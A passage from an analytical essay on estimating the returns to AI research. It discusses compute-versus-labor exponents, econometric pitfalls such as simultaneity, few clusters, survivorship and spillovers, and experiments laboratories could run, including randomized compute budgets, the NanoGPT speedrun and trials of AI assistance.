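The poll also asked about having ten times more compute. The median answer was a speedup of only 1.18 times, an exponent of 0.07. Under Cobb-Douglas, the exponent would be the same for more compute as for less. A constant-elasticity function that fits both medians has a σ of about 0.6, which means that compute is a bottleneck when it is scarce and that adding more helps little once it is plentiful. This is only weak evidence, because the poll had six respondents and their answers ranged from no slowdown to working at a fifth of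 their usual speed. A Twitter poll with 185 responses gave a larger median gain from ten times the compute, toward the upper end of a range from 1.2 to 2 times.

Davidson and Houlden get their exponent of 0.3 for compute by taking its exponent of 0.5 in research effort and reducing it by their penalty for parallel work. When they separately calculate the first speedup from automation, they apply the penalty only to the number of researchers, so compute keeps its exponent of 0.5.

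Budgets suggest a larger role for compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending, and they use 0.67 as the exponent. The lower figure matches a press report that Whitfill cited in an online discussion, which said OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses 0.67.

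*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses spending shares but reaches nearly the opposite result. Labor accounts for about 70% of R&D spending in US National Science Foundation data, so the paper gives labor an exponent of 0.7 and everything else 0.3. That split may suit technology as a whole, which the paper is discussing at that point, but AI laboratories spend very differently.

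In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa puts compute's share of the combined exponent between 0.65 and 0.88. Kwa calls the model's parameter values basically educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around.

The last column of the table shows how much faster research would go with 100 times the labor and the same compute. It assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, exponents that add up to 1, and no duplication among researchers.

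| Source | Basis | Compute exponent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, poll | Six safety researchers | 0.22 | 36× |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Spending on R&D in general | 0.3 | 25× |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, value used | Judgment based on the poll | 0.40 | 16× |
| Davidson and Houlden | Assumption | 0.5 | 10× |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Spending on AI research | 0.67 | 4.6× |
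| METR | Educated guesses | 0.65–0.88 | 1.7–5× |

The exponent also affects whether progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the return to all research inputs at OpenAI is about 0.95. With compute fixed, this return is multiplied by labor's share of one third, which gives an r of about 0.32. They note that the same adjustment brings all their estimates for AI software below 1, including those based on counts of published papers.

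### Beyond the observed mix of inputs

Automation could move the ratio of labor to compute in AI research far from today's. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labor for the same compute.

This has no historical precedent. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI imply that compute spending per employee rose about fourfold over three years, which is a much smaller change and in the opposite direction. A σ estimated while compute per employee was rising applies to a large increase in labor only if σ is constant across the whole range. Whitfill agrees that it might not be. If σ fell over time, an acceleration could begin and then fade once σ dropped below 1.

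Kwa's model uses Cobb-Douglas, which sets σ to 1, and Kwa argues that the model extrapolates less far than it appears to. In the model, compute keeps growing and AI never automates quite all of the work, so the ratio of effective labor to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that matters. The more complex AI Futures Model, which succeeded the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, has a central substitution parameter of −0.15, equivalent to a σ of 0.87. Kwa argues that the difference in σ hardly affects the results over such a limited range.

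The table shows research effort, relative to its starting level, when compute stays fixed and labor has a weight of a quarter, which is near the middle of Kwa's range.

| Increase in labor | σ = 1 | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| 100× | 3.16 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| 900× | 5.48 | 3.19 | 1.33 |

Kwa is right about the comparison with the AI Futures Model. The two differ by 7% at 10 times the labor and by less than a quarter at 100 times, which is small compared with the disagreement over the exponent itself. But this defense works only if σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.5, nearly all the gains from extra labor come before labor has grown tenfold. The defense also doesn't cover Davidson and Houlden's scenario, where labor grows 900-fold at once and the choice between σ = 0.87 and σ = 1 changes the result by a factor of 1.7.

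Past spending does rule out some combinations. Suppose σ were 0.5 for raw compute, and labor and compute had equal weight at the start of the invented example. By the end, when compute per researcher had risen 32-fold, doubling compute would raise research effort by only 1.5%. A laboratory in that position would spend almost its whole budget on people, but OpenAI spent more on research compute than on salaries. Expecting a severe compute bottleneck therefore requires something like the version with experiments, in which larger models keep compute scarce.

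Better software might ease the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the compute that experiments need, and that some algorithmic progress may not need experiments at all. If every doubling of software also doubled the number of experiments that the same chips could run, labor and experiments would grow together and σ would no longer matter. Progress would accelerate whenever the sum of the exponents on labor and compute exceeded β, a much easier condition to meet. Whitfill and Wu's version with experiments excludes this because it assumes that better algorithms also make frontier models proportionally more demanding to match. A laboratory could avoid that by no longer scaling up its models, at least for a while.

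Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as identical, so their estimates cannot show whether better researchers could make up for scarce compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments. Someone who picks the right experiment first needs fewer of them, so skill might replace compute even where extra staff could not. But thousands of copies of one excellent researcher would share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut the speed of research by between 5% and 72%.

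## Few labs that choose their own inputs and learn from each other

A laboratory's budget depends partly on how well its research is going. Suppose its researchers find an unusually good algorithm in January. Investors hear about it and put in more money, and by December the laboratory has twice the staff and chips of a rival that had no such luck. An analyst who compares the two will credit the extra inputs with some progress that came from the January discovery. Economists call this problem simultaneity. Whitfill's warning about laboratories that choose their training data based on the quality of their algorithms was one example.

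Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, with better AI bringing in revenue or investment that pays for more research. They note that laboratories get most of the money they spend from investors, who act on expectations, rather than from current revenue. This makes the bias harder to correct, because investors may pay for a breakthrough before it happens.

### Which way the bias runs

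With a single input, two equations describe the problem, with every quantity in logarithms:

pace of progress = a · effort + luck

effort = k · luck + other causes

Luck covers everything that makes a laboratory's research unusually productive in a given year. The number k is the percentage by which the laboratory raises its effort when luck makes its research 1% more productive. Other causes are unrelated to luck, such as a rich parent company. If V is the variance of luck and W is the variance of the other causes, a regression of pace on effort gives

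a + k·V / (k²·V + W)

The second term is the bias, and it has the same sign as k. Suppose a is 0.3, k is 0.5, and luck and the other causes have equal variance. The regression then gives 0.7 for a. If β, the exponent for increasing difficulty, is 0.4, the analyst calculates r as 1.75 when it is really 0.75, and so forecasts an acceleration that would not happen.

The bias can also be downward. If a laboratory that falls behind hires more people to catch up, k is negative. With k at −0.5, the regression gives −0.1, as though research slightly slowed progress.

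The bias can be large even when budgets respond only weakly to luck. If luck were the only reason that budgets varied, the regression would give a + 1/k, which grows as k shrinks. The bias shrinks when budgets also vary for reasons unrelated to luck. With W ten times as large as V, the estimate in the first example would be 0.35, close to the true value.

Studies of ordinary firms show signs of this feedback. Hall and colleagues cite several that find a higher R&D elasticity when they measure R&D capital at the end of the year rather than the beginning, especially when they follow each firm over time. Hall and colleagues suggest that good sales during the year raise R&D spending before the year ends.

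Dividing the growth rate of a lab's software by the growth rate of its research effort avoids some of the problem. If both grow steadily, the ratio gives the right return whatever caused the lab to expand, unless something else, such as ideas from rivals, is also steadily improving its software.

### Remedies and the data they need

The usual remedy is to use a firm's past inputs as instruments. A firm can't have chosen last year's research staff in response to this year's luck, so an economist can base the estimate on just the part of this year's staffing that last year's staffing predicts. The generalized method of moments (GMM) combines many such instruments by searching for coefficients that leave the unexplained part of output uncorrelated with all of them.

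Economists often apply GMM to yearly changes to remove permanent differences between firms. The instruments must then predict changes in a firm's R&D, and past levels of R&D do this poorly because R&D behaves almost like a random walk. Hall and colleagues report that GMM estimates based on changes alone can be very imprecise. Adding equations in levels makes the estimates more precise and often brings them close to those from ordinary regression. The similarity might mean that simultaneity is a minor problem, or that the added instruments suffer from the same bias as the ordinary regression.

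Even a fairly large dataset may not be enough for GMM to give reliable estimates. *Do Spillovers Matter When Estimating Private Returns to R&D?* (Eberhardt, Helmers and Strauss, 2011) applied the combined version of GMM to 2,518 yearly observations from 119 series, each covering one manufacturing industry in one country. The method estimated an elasticity of −0.52 for labor, which would mean that hiring workers reduces output, and 0.31 for R&D. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and the instruments failed a standard test of validity. With different past years as instruments, the R&D elasticity never exceeded 0.05.

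Using past inputs as instruments would be even harder for AI laboratories. If a laboratory's staff grows at nearly the same rate every year, its past size is little help in predicting when growth will be unusually fast. Investors' foresight also weakens the case for these instruments. If investors financed hiring in 2024 because they expected a breakthrough in 2025, the 2024 headcount is correlated with the laboratory's luck in 2025.

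Other remedies try to infer luck from what a firm buys. A factory orders more materials in a productive year, so its orders are evidence of its productivity. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a framework for measuring what firms gain from AI, adopts a version of this method by Ackerberg and colleagues. The first step fits a flexible curve relating output to labor, capital and materials, to remove random noise. The second step predicts each firm's productivity from its productivity the year before and treats the difference as a surprise. The economist then looks for labor and capital elasticities that leave the surprise unrelated to this year's capital and last year's labor, assuming the firm chose both before the surprise occurred.

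The curve in the first step is a third-order polynomial in three variables, which has 20 coefficients. Whitfill and Wu's study of compute bottlenecks has about 25 yearly observations, which would leave roughly five to estimate everything else. The method would also need a laboratory equivalent of materials, an input that the laboratory buys more of whenever research goes well. Compute rented by the month might serve, but not during a chip shortage, when a laboratory with promising ideas may be unable to rent more.

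Some economists have tried to do without instruments by relating a firm's output, labor and materials to its plant and R&D capital, the inputs it can't change quickly. Hall and colleagues describe two such studies. One found that R&D mattered more relative to plant than the ordinary regression had suggested, while the other generally found lower R&D elasticities. So the direction of the correction is uncertain even for ordinary firms, which economists have studied for decades.

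### Four laboratories, not 25 observations

A conventional standard error treats each year at each laboratory as independent evidence, so it is too small when the same cause affects a laboratory's results for several years. For example, a laboratory with a gifted research director may do better than expected for five years running, and those five years are closer to one independent observation than to five.

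Economists test for this with placebo regressions, in which they invent a meaningless variable and count how often it appears to matter. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan did this in 2004 with invented laws and more than 500,000 observations of people's incomes. The correlation between observations in the same group was only about 0.03, but standard errors that ignored it made the invented laws appear significant more than 67% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

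The standard correction treats all observations from one group, or cluster, as related. It works well when there are many similar clusters. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, no number of clusters is safe in every case, and even 200 can be too few, though 20 can be enough in favorable conditions. The correction does especially badly when one cluster dominates. In simulations where half of the observations came from one of 201 clusters, tests that should have been wrong 5% of the time were wrong almost 50% of the time.

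The AI data have both problems. Whitfill and Wu's data cover only four laboratories. Of the 25 lab-years they list, DeepMind accounts for 11, OpenAI for nine, and Anthropic and DeepSeek together for five, so the effective number of clusters is not much more than two.

A common adjustment for few clusters is to widen the margin of error. With four clusters, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. For Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate of σ, 2.58, the larger of their two standard errors would give an interval from about 0.5 to 4.7. That range is consistent with either a severe compute bottleneck or none. According to the guide, even this adjustment is often too small.

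A method called the wild bootstrap usually does better than the t test. It repeatedly reverses the sign of all the unexplained variation in randomly chosen clusters and checks how often a result as large as the real one appears. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) compares the two methods in simulations where only some clusters receive a treatment. In one case with few clusters, the t test detected a nonexistent effect 16% of the time and the wild bootstrap 8.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With six treated and six untreated clusters, the bootstrap's rate fell to the intended 5%, but the t test's was still 9.5%.

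A more basic problem is that the wild bootstrap cannot produce a result significant at the 5% level with only four laboratories. There are 16 ways to assign signs to four clusters, and they form eight mirror-image pairs that give equally large results, so even the strongest possible finding would appear by chance one time in eight. Reaching the 5% level would require at least six laboratories. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that the method appears to require inputs to be distributed similarly in every cluster, which is doubtful for a group that includes DeepMind in 2014 and DeepSeek in 2024.

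### Laboratories missing from the data

All four of those laboratories succeeded. Failed laboratories drop out of the data because they leave few models to test and seldom have published staff figures. Their absence can bias estimates in two directions at once.

Suppose there are four laboratories, two small and two large, and one of each size is lucky. The small ones double their software 0.6 and 1.4 times a year, and the large ones 1.0 and 1.8 times, so the large ones are 0.4 doublings a year faster on average. Suppose investors then abandon any laboratory with fewer than 0.8 doublings a year, and the unlucky small one closes. The remaining small laboratory has 1.4 doublings a year, the same as the average of the two large ones. An analyst who compared only the survivors would conclude that extra research effort has no effect.

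But average progress among the survivors is 1.4 doublings a year, compared with 1.2 for all four. If the failed laboratory's inputs had been growing at the same rate as the survivors', an analyst who divided the survivors' software growth by their input growth would overestimate the return. Omitting the failed laboratory therefore biases two common methods in opposite directions.

Economists who studied firms could partly check for a similar problem. Many of their samples include only firms that report R&D, but a few researchers estimated a stock of knowledge for the other firms and included them too. Hall and colleagues report that returns were not fundamentally different for the two groups. The check still left out firms that had closed or did not publish accounts.

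### Learning from rivals

A laboratory's software also improves because of research that others paid for. Hall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of spillover. In a rent spillover, a customer pays less for a product that incorporates research than the product is worth to them. In a knowledge spillover, one firm's discovery helps another firm with its own research. AI laboratories benefit from both, and each distorts the data differently.

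A published paper can speed up progress at every laboratory, but the effort behind it is recorded only at the laboratory that wrote it. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published the two advances that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, account for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023. An analyst who related OpenAI's software progress to its headcount over those years would credit its staff with discoveries made elsewhere.

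When a researcher changes employer, the data show one person fewer at the first laboratory and one more at the second, although both now have the knowledge. Open weights, the parameters of a finished model released for anyone to use, let a newcomer skip years of work. In distillation, a laboratory trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If it buys those answers at the ordinary price, it gets the results of a great deal of research cheaply, and its own few researchers look remarkably productive.

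Economists can sometimes use timing to separate the effects of a firm's own research from spillovers. Hall and colleagues cite a study in which a firm's own R&D took five to six years to affect productivity and other firms' R&D took seven to eleven. An AI lab can start using another lab's model on the day of its release, so yearly data could not separate the two effects.

Eberhardt and colleagues asked whether economists can ignore spillovers when estimating only what an industry gains from its own R&D. Using data on 12 manufacturing industries in ten rich countries from 1980 to 2005, they show that a shared trend biases the estimate in the same way as luck does in the funding example. If a wave of new ideas raises an industry's R&D by 10% and, separately, raises its output by 2%, the estimated elasticity is too high by 0.2.

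Yearly terms in a regression remove shared trends only if those trends affect every industry equally. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore added the yearly averages of output and of each input across all industries, and let the effects of these averages differ by industry. The table compares some of their results, with ranges derived from their published test statistics.

| Method | R&D elasticity | Approximate 95% range |
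|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression with yearly terms | 0.096 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Also removing permanent differences between industries | 0.063 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Shared shocks with unequal effects, and delays | 0.037 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
| Shared shocks with unequal effects, and a separate equation for each industry | 0.035 | −0.12 to 0.19 |

The elasticity falls by almost two thirds and is no longer statistically significant. Eberhardt and colleagues conclude that private returns are modest at best once an economist allows for spillovers and other shared shocks. (One version that allowed for shared shocks still gave 0.083, but the errors in different industries remained correlated, so it had not removed the problem it was meant to solve.)

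The ranges support a weaker conclusion. Both lower estimates are compatible with an elasticity of 0.096 and with zero. The very narrow range in the first row is no more convincing, because its standard error treats as many as 26 years of data from one industry as independent. The data show that economists can't separate the effects of an industry's own research from those of everything that happened alongside it, which doesn't mean the research achieved little. Eberhardt and colleagues expect the total return to society to be substantially higher, though their method can't estimate it.

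Adding a variable for other people's research doesn't solve the problem either. In a study listed by Eberhardt and colleagues, Keller measured foreign R&D by matching countries with random trading partners and still found a significant spillover. Knowledge is unlikely to have flowed through partners chosen at random, so at least part of that estimate probably reflects trends common to all the countries.

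Eberhardt and colleagues' own method needs many series, because luck averages out only across many industries. With four laboratories, each makes up a quarter of the average that is supposed to represent the others. The method also needs long series, so Eberhardt and colleagues dropped Germany, Portugal and Sweden, which had only 11 to 15 years of data, from their most flexible models. DeepMind, the longest-running laboratory in Whitfill and Wu's data, has 11 years.

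### One laboratory's returns and the field's

Hall and colleagues point out that what counts as a spillover depends on the unit under study. What one laboratory learns from another is a spillover for the laboratory but an ordinary return on research for the field. So r has one value for the laboratory and another for the field, and one can be above 1 while the other is below it.

Suppose a laboratory's pace of progress has an exponent of 0.2 on its own research effort and 0.3 on everyone else's, and β is 0.4. If only one laboratory automates its research, its r is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and its progress slows. If every laboratory automates and they keep learning from each other at the same rate, r is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and progress accelerates. If they all automate but keep their discoveries secret, r is again 0.5 for each laboratory.

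Dividing a single laboratory's software growth by the growth of its own effort may give the wrong ratio for forecasting either one laboratory pulling ahead or the whole field. If the laboratory's effort triples each year while the rest of the field's grows by 50%, the ratio settles at about 0.78, which is too high for the first forecast and too low for the second.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* analyzes the field as a whole and counts everyone in occupations relevant to AI research as labor. This suits forecasts about AI in general better, because most of the learning between laboratories happens inside the field. But it reduces the data to a single series, and the result applies only if laboratories keep sharing as much as they have in the past. A forecast in which the leading laboratory hides its best methods needs the lower number, which nobody has estimated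 well.

### How similar laboratories help

The leading AI laboratories build similar products with one dominant technology, and evaluators can give all of their models the same tests. A single equation is therefore more plausible for four developers of language models than for a group of chemical and aircraft companies. The similarity should also make the standard errors more reliable, because the wild bootstrap and the t test both work better when clusters resemble each other.

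But the labs' similarity, which makes it reasonable to pool their data, also makes spillovers larger. An aircraft company has little use for a new way to make dye, whereas almost any improvement to one language model could help with another. This makes it harder to tell which lab's research produced the progress.

### Chip shortages and export controls

Outside events that changed labs' inputs would help with simultaneity, collinearity and spillovers all at once. Compute is the input most likely to change this way, because a factory delay or a government decision can affect its supply regardless of how any lab's research is going. To be a valid instrument, an event would have to change research compute noticeably, happen for reasons unrelated to the lab's luck, and affect measured progress only through research compute.

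A worldwide chip shortage easily meets the first condition. But as with any industry-wide event, an analyst would have to compare labs that it affected differently, such as those that had and had not secured chips in advance. That comparison may fail the second condition, because a lab that expected a breakthrough had more reason to sign a large contract early.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a shortage also reduces the compute for training final models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If a shortage stopped training compute from growing, better algorithms would eventually stop raising capability. Research would then appear to have stalled even if researchers were still improving algorithms.

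A shortage might also change what researchers work on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year. If a lab expected a long shortage, it could switch to methods that save compute, and its measured efficiency might rise while it ran fewer experiments. An analyst would then underestimate how much research depends on compute.

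American export controls on advanced chips provide a clearer comparison because they restrict Chinese laboratories and not American ones. They are a valid instrument only if governments did not time them in response to Chinese progress and the affected laboratories could not rent the same chips abroad. The controls must also not have led those laboratories to rely more on distillation or open weights, because either would raise their measured progress without any research of their own.

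Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when an event affects only one laboratory. The regression then fits that laboratory's average exactly, and the formula for the standard error leaves out the effect of chance on that average. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more. DeepSeek is the only Chinese laboratory in Whitfill and Wu's data, so a comparison based on export controls would have this problem even if more American laboratories were added.

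Even a perfect compute shock would reveal only the exponent on compute, c, but r depends on the exponent on labor, a. An analyst could calculate a from c if steady growth had already determined a weighted sum of the two. In the earlier example, where β was 1 and 0.5a + 1.0c had to equal 1.1, r is 0.6 if c is 0.8. But an error of 0.1 in c changes r by 0.2, so r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

Overall progress after a compute shock would reveal even less about labor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes a rough calculation in which halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by 50% if research needs only compute, and by about 45% if it also needs people and their numbers keep growing. An analyst would have to measure the slowdown to within a few percentage points to tell these cases apart. A shock to labor would be more informative, but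 researchers who leave a lab in large numbers often doubt its prospects and take what they know to a rival.

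## Experiments inside AI labs as a substitute for historical regressions

Economists who study R&D made more progress when they looked for rules that changed the price of research for some firms but not for similar ones. In 2008, for example, the British government extended its more generous R&D tax relief to firms with assets of up to €86 million. Firms just under the limit are very similar to those just over it, so a sudden jump in patents at the limit is probably due to the relief. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

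*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) applied it to British administrative records. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, firms just below the limit filed about 5% more patents than firms just above it, a gap that did not exist before 2008. An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, estimated the price elasticity of R&D at about 2.6, meaning that a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research raised spending on it by roughly 2.6%.

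This largely deals with simultaneity, because a lucky year in the laboratory doesn't decide which side of the limit a firm falls on. If the relief raised patents only by raising R&D, dividing the increase in patents by the increase in R&D would also give λ, the exponent on research effort in the production of ideas. It wouldn't give β, because firms on both sides of the limit start with similar knowledge, so the difficulty of finding new ideas cancels out when they are compared. The estimate also might not apply to much larger companies, because firms of this size are often short of cash, which is probably why they responded so strongly.

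Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found spillovers to other firms working on similar technology. If a firm above the limit learns from one below it, both file more patents, and the gap between them understates the relief's effect. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers* (2024) shows that the design measures the total effect of extending the relief to everyone if spillovers reach only firms very close in size, compared with the range of sizes in the analysis. Knowledge is unlikely to stay within such a narrow band, since firms working on similar technology can be of any size.

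AI has no comparable threshold, and there are too few leading laboratories to compare on either side of one. But each laboratory sets the budgets of many research teams, so it could vary those budgets itself. It could measure the growth of its software, its spending on each input, and the exponents on labor (a) and compute (c) at today's mix of the two. A trial of a few months could not measure β directly, because β describes how progress slows over several doublings.

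### Random compute budgets

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. This would let the laboratory estimate c, but to estimate a it would also have to randomize staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing so but concede that it would be expensive.

The size of the variation in compute matters more than the number of teams. Suppose c is 0.3 and teams' pace varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of about 50%. If half the teams got twice the usual compute, they would progress 23% faster on average, and the laboratory would need about 180 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If that half got ten times the usual compute, the laboratory would need fewer than 20 teams.

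Cunningham and colleagues list two cheaper options. One is to randomize AI labor instead of human labor. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. In principle, a, c and σ can be calculated from the three answers. The table shows how much faster a team would work with extra labor and the same compute, assuming the inputs have equal weight and doubling both raises the pace by 52%.

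| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.19× | 1.23× | 1.25× |
| Ten times as much | 1.43× | 2.00× | 2.41× |

No manager could reliably tell 1.19 from 1.23, so a survey about doubling would provide almost no information about σ. A tenfold increase would be much more informative. Few laboratories could hire ten times as many people for a trial, but they could give a team ten times as many AI agents, which is also closer to what forecasters want to know. The agents also run on chips, so the laboratory would have to fix each team's compute for experiments separately from what its agents use.

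Spillovers are also a problem here. If every team adopts a well-funded team's discovery within a week, the difference between teams shrinks and the estimate of c is too low. The laboratory could make teams wait before sharing, though this would slow its own research.

### Old algorithms at several scales

A laboratory could also train models with its old and current recipes at a series of compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with very small models and had to extrapolate to larger ones, but a leading laboratory could run the experiment most of the way to the frontier. The runs would measure software growth separately from compute growth and show how software growth depends on scale. They would not determine r, because they measure only the output of research.

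If each run's budget is a tenth of the next larger one's, all the smaller runs together add only about 11% to the cost of the largest. Stopping at a tenth of frontier scale would therefore save about 90% of the money and leave only a tenfold extrapolation. The same runs could also test at a larger scale whether most progress comes from data, by swapping old and new training data while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.

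### Trials of AI assistance

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa 2026) recounts that the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of this was due to inexperience with the tools, but the result is still a good reason to prefer trials to surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, and METR suspects this was because they had such findings in mind.

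A trial of this kind measures how much AI raises an individual worker's output, but not how much the extra output speeds up the laboratory's progress, which depends on a.

These trials have become harder to run because people now lose so much by working without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tests an easier method. An AI model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Staff chose which tasks to give the agent, and presumably chose ones that suited it, so these figures are better read as upper bounds.

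A laboratory could instead give half its researchers the newest model and the other half its predecessor. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability, because they have almost no evidence on it for their calibration. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain relationship in their model is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress.

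### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, already provides some of this evidence on a small scale. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and a description of the idea behind it. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

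The contest fixes the hardware and the target, so its measure of output is unusually clean. Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that almost all of the gain came from needing fewer operations rather than running the same operations faster.

The inputs are much harder to measure. METR attributes a 6.7-fold training speedup to techniques that contestants took directly from existing papers and software, a 3-fold speedup to adaptations of earlier work, and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas invented in the contest. The techniques taken directly from existing work therefore account for more than half of the progress on a log scale. An analyst who related the total speedup to the contestants' own effort would greatly overstate what that effort achieved.

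Four of the records each credit an AI agent alongside a human. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but pointed out that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same.

The records don't include failed attempts, so an agent that succeeded on its third try would have the same entry as one that succeeded on its three-thousandth. Nobody has published how much compute the four agents used or how closely people directed them. Contamination is also possible, since a model may have seen the contest's code, or the papers behind it, during training. Starting an agent from the latest record stops it from copying later ones, but the agent may still draw on useful ideas it learned from the literature.

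The contest's model has only 124 million parameters, so an idea that works on it may fail on a model a thousand times larger. Some ideas do transfer, such as Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun that developers of large models such as Kimi K2 have adopted. But pretraining is only one part of AI research, and faster progress there may not speed up the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR experiment that did track effort, recording what an agent spent on AI and on experiments as it worked alone on the speedrun. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains roughly leveled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. People's returns diminished much more slowly, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agent's curve comes from a single run and the human figure from interviews. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds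 that the study leaves out the most common arrangement, in which people and AI work together. The experiment measures the return to spending more on one model, but a forecaster would also need to know how much more spending a better model could use before its gains leveled off.

### From eight times the code to twice the output

AI labs have published more about their staff's output than about experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in merged code from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that researchers' output has still more than doubled, but this argument depends on several economic assumptions.

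The calculation assumes a researcher spent half of each day coding before AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, coding then has an exponent of 0.5. If code increases eightfold and all other work stays the same, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa then varies σ, which here measures how easily code replaces a researcher's other work. This changes the answer less than one might expect. If thinking is the bottleneck, extra code helps little, but researchers would also spend less time coding. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, and this would free many hours for thinking.

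| σ between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column barely changes because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.39), where a small change in σ has almost no effect. The time spent coding varies greatly with σ, so Anthropic could narrow down σ just by recording how researchers spend their time.

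The estimate is more sensitive to the original share of time spent coding. If that share is one third, total output exactly doubles, and if it is 30%, output rises 1.87-fold. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and total output then rises about 2.1-fold. If researchers also spent 40% of their time coding rather than 50%, output rises only 1.8-fold, so two fairly modest changes bring the estimate below 2.

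Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two, because code per person kept rising, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, after AI was already writing most of it. If AI speeds up routine coding more than important coding, the uplift is 2.33 to 2.66. But the basic estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.

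The most doubtful assumption is that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code at METR, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may write such code because it has become easy and fun. The developers in the 2025 trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up, so it is optimistic to assume that Anthropic's staff know the value of an extra hour of coding. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is plausible, but the count of merged code can't establish it.

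Doubling each researcher's output is also not the same as doubling the pace of research. Kwa cites exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which imply that an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which describes research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The test is weak because any labor exponent below two thirds would also fit. If Anthropic published good measurements of both the uplift and the change in pace, an analyst could calculate the labor exponent instead of assuming it.

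### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues offer a wish list of data that laboratories could feasibly share. The table matches the three biggest unknowns with the problems that better data would reduce.

| Data | Problems it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, including training compute since 2024 | Estimates of software growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year; larger training runs that look like better software |
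| Spending on staff, data, experiments and AI assistance | Labor and compute that grow together; missing inputs; the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Treating human and AI researchers as interchangeable; returns that change as AI takes over more work |

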